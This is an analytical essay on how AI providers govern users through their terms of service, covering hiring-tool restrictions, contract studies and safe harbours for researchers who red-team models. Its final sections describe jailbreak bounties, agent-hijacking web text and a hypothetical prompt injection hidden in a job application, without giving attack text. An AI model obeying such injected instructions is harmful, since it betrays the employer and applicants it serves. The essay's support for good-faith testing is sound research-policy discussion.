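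Public criticism therefore worked faster here than any regulator could have. But Anthropic kept the restriction and agreed only to stop hiding it. The critics were well-known experts who used the product and had large audiences. The 370 applicants whose applications the recruiter rejected unread don't know about each other and could hardly start a similar campaign.

Revenue can give a provider reason to keep its rules strict or to loosen them. Providers sometimes put their rules ahead of a large customer, as Anthropic did when it gave up Pentagon work over two limits. Other companies use a lack of rules as a selling point. In 2024, Klyman found that Mistral advertised its models as "customizable at will" while OpenAI advertised its monitoring for misuse. A bank that fears a scandal may prefer the supplier that monitors, while a company with something to hide will prefer the other.

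### Rules that favour the company that writes them

A company writing its own terms can choose what suits it and, unlike a legislature, does not have to balance the interests of people who disagree. Equitable Growth reports that, of the 100 generative AI contracts Newman and Sawicki reviewed, 96% let the provider change the terms without the other side's consent, and 42% did not require it to meaningfully inform users of changes. Some waived jury trials only for claims that users brought against the provider.

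Safety rules can also benefit the provider. A ban on training models with Claude's outputs may keep dangerous capabilities away from careless developers, but it also hinders competitors. The hidden restriction in Fable 5 had the same two effects. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive came first, and the company doesn't have to explain itself to a court or a parliament.

Edwards, Szpotakowski and Cifrodelli (2025), in *Private Ordering, Generative AI and the ‘Platformisation Paradigm’*, studied this kind of self-interest in an early set of terms. They and two other co-authors collected the terms and privacy policies of 13 services between January and March 2023 and compared the clauses on copyright, data protection and disputes. Six services produced text, four images, and three audio or video. The sample included ChatGPT, Midjourney and, in China, Baidu's ERNIE.

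Nearly every service gave users ownership of the outputs, and all of them made users responsible if an output infringed someone's copyright. Most also handled complaints as a video-sharing site would, with takedown requests and threats to ban repeat offenders. Edwards and colleagues conclude that providers were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries that store other people's content.

Model providers are a poor match for websites that host users' posts. Lawmakers protected those websites from liability because the users supplied the content. When someone types "a castle at sunset" into an image generator, the user supplies four words and the model makes the picture. Edwards and colleagues also argue that most models fall outside the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes hosts explain their moderation decisions. Providers would then be able to disclaim responsibility for content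 as hosts do, without the duties the Act places on hosts. The researchers want the EU to extend the Act to models.

This small pilot study covered mostly consumer terms, and the researchers could not obtain contracts between businesses. Large providers have since begun to indemnify business customers against copyright claims, which a neutral intermediary would have no reason to do. But a later study by Pandit and colleagues suggests that little has changed for consumers.

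### People who never agreed to the terms

The customer at least clicked to accept the contract, but the rejected job applicant never agreed to it, and nobody asked her what the rules on hiring should be. Anthropic revises its policy partly in response to feedback from customers, whom the rules restrict. Midjourney bluntly told its users "We are not a democracy" in its 2023 terms.

She would also struggle to complain, because the employer must tell her about the AI but doesn't have to name its provider. She may never learn whose rules protected her, or whom to tell if the employer broke them.

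Defenders of private rules can reply that imperfect rules now are better than none. Anthropic's rule that a qualified person must review rankings already applies, while the EU AI Act's rules on hiring tools are still a year away. Even unenforced rules have some effect. Klyman points out that most companies are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy anyway. For example, a supermarket chain that reads Anthropic's rule may well tell its recruiter to open every application.

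This reply is a good argument for keeping the rules, but few critics want to abolish them. Henderson and Lemley, for instance, would rather have statutes set such rules, and providers' terms don't prevent that. The reply is a much weaker argument for delaying legislation. Newman and Sawicki worry that contracts will distort the law if legislators leave AI to them because, as Equitable Growth explains, terms that keep disputes out of court also keep judges from setting precedents.

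Governments could instead build on the terms providers have already written. Klyman suggests encouraging developers to enforce their bans on unlawful use in specific ways. China goes further by requiring companies to submit their terms to a regulator before they offer a generative AI service to the public. Edwards and colleagues think a similar process could standardise terms and remove abusive ones. But this process would give the public a say only where the regulator is accountable to the public, and a censor could use it to require bans like Baidu's on "subverting state power".

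### Lessons from social media and clothing factories

Social media companies have governed billions of people by contract for two decades. Scholars found that users seldom read the terms, and that platforms applied them unpredictably and gave users little chance to appeal. Competition did not correct this, because people who left a network could not take their friends with them. The EU eventually required platforms to write clear rules, give reasons for their decisions and provide a complaints process. AI customers can switch providers more easily than social media users can switch networks, which is one reason to expect better terms, at least for businesses.

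In another respect AI is harder to supervise. Anyone can look at public posts and check whether a platform removes what it says it removes, but a chatbot's answers are normally visible only to the user and the provider.

In the 1990s, clothing brands began using private rules for a different purpose, requiring foreign factories to follow codes of conduct on pay, hours and safety. In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause analysed audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers and found that monitoring alone achieved little. Conditions improved more where Nike also helped factories schedule their work and raise quality. Similarly, a model provider could supply hiring tools with a review screen that makes each application easy to read, which might do more than another warning.

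Workers also found that a code written for their benefit gave them no rights. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), employees of foreign factories sued Walmart because its suppliers had broken the code in their supply contracts. A US appeals court held that Walmart had reserved the right to inspect the factories but had not promised the workers that it would. The rejected applicant is in much the same position with Anthropic.

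A private contract can protect people better when their representatives can enforce it. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, many brands signed a safety agreement with trade unions. Because the unions were parties to the agreement, they could take a brand to binding arbitration. Job applicants, tenants and patients have no comparable representative in the contracts for AI models.

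### Researchers who break the rules by testing them

Independent researchers could provide some of the missing supervision, but they may have to break a provider's terms to do it. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, had to ask custom GPTs for forbidden replies to test them. Anthropic bans jailbreaking, and training models on Claude's outputs, unless it has authorised the work, so researchers who want to criticise the company must sometimes ask its permission first.

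Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined the policies of seven AI developers and drew on their own experience of testing models. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often, and repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist investigating whether its model copied films and other works. The team spoke mainly to researchers who had gone ahead, so there is little evidence on how many gave up.

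Their solution has two parts. The first is a legal safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. The company could still sue a criminal who posed as a researcher, because the protection depends on what the person did. The company could not promise immunity from prosecution, which only governments can offer.

A technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a university could vet researchers, give them access through its own API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the provider could promise to decide appeals within a fixed time and give reasons, ideally with independent review. Either would take some of the choice away from a company that may not want to hear the results.

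More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OpenAI had already extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues found its scope unclear.

Providers have since been more willing to pay for specific tests than to open their models to any careful researcher. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public programme that rewards reports of safety problems, such as website text that can hijack a user's agent at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, except in private campaigns on subjects such as biological risks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden request. It began in 2024 as an invitation-only scheme.

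Anthropic's main bug bounty programme covers flaws in its code and infrastructure but excludes jailbreaks and harmful outputs. In the May 2026 rules, Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who it decides, "in our sole determination", have acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had objected to this kind of wording two years earlier. Researchers also need Anthropic's written confirmation before they tell anyone else about a flaw, although the company says it supports their right to publish.

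HackerOne, which runs the platform for these programmes, released a standard safe harbour for AI research on January 20, 2026. Companies that adopt it promise to grant researchers limited exemptions from restrictive terms, to support them if someone else pursues them, and not to sue them, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). HackerOne says a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and cannot withdraw the protection afterwards. Adoption is voluntary, and the May 2026 record of Anthropic's programme does not show that the company had adopted it.

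HackerOne wrote the document partly because the law left a gap. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but this does not necessarily cover all AI research, as HackerOne's Ilona Cohen explains in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, a model that ranks older applicants lower has a serious flaw that does not involve a security breach.

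The contract language itself is easy to write. IBM waives any terms that conflict with its standard for good-faith security research, so a researcher who meets the standard does not breach those terms. A model provider could do the same for safety research with one sentence in its usage policy.

The difficulty is greater when several companies provide parts of a product. HackerOne's safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Suppose the firm behind the hiring tool adopts it and invites a researcher to look for problems. She can submit identical applications with different ages without apparently breaking any of Anthropic's rules. But if she hides an instruction in an application to see whether Claude obeys it, that is prompt injection, and she needs Anthropic's permission as well as the firm's.
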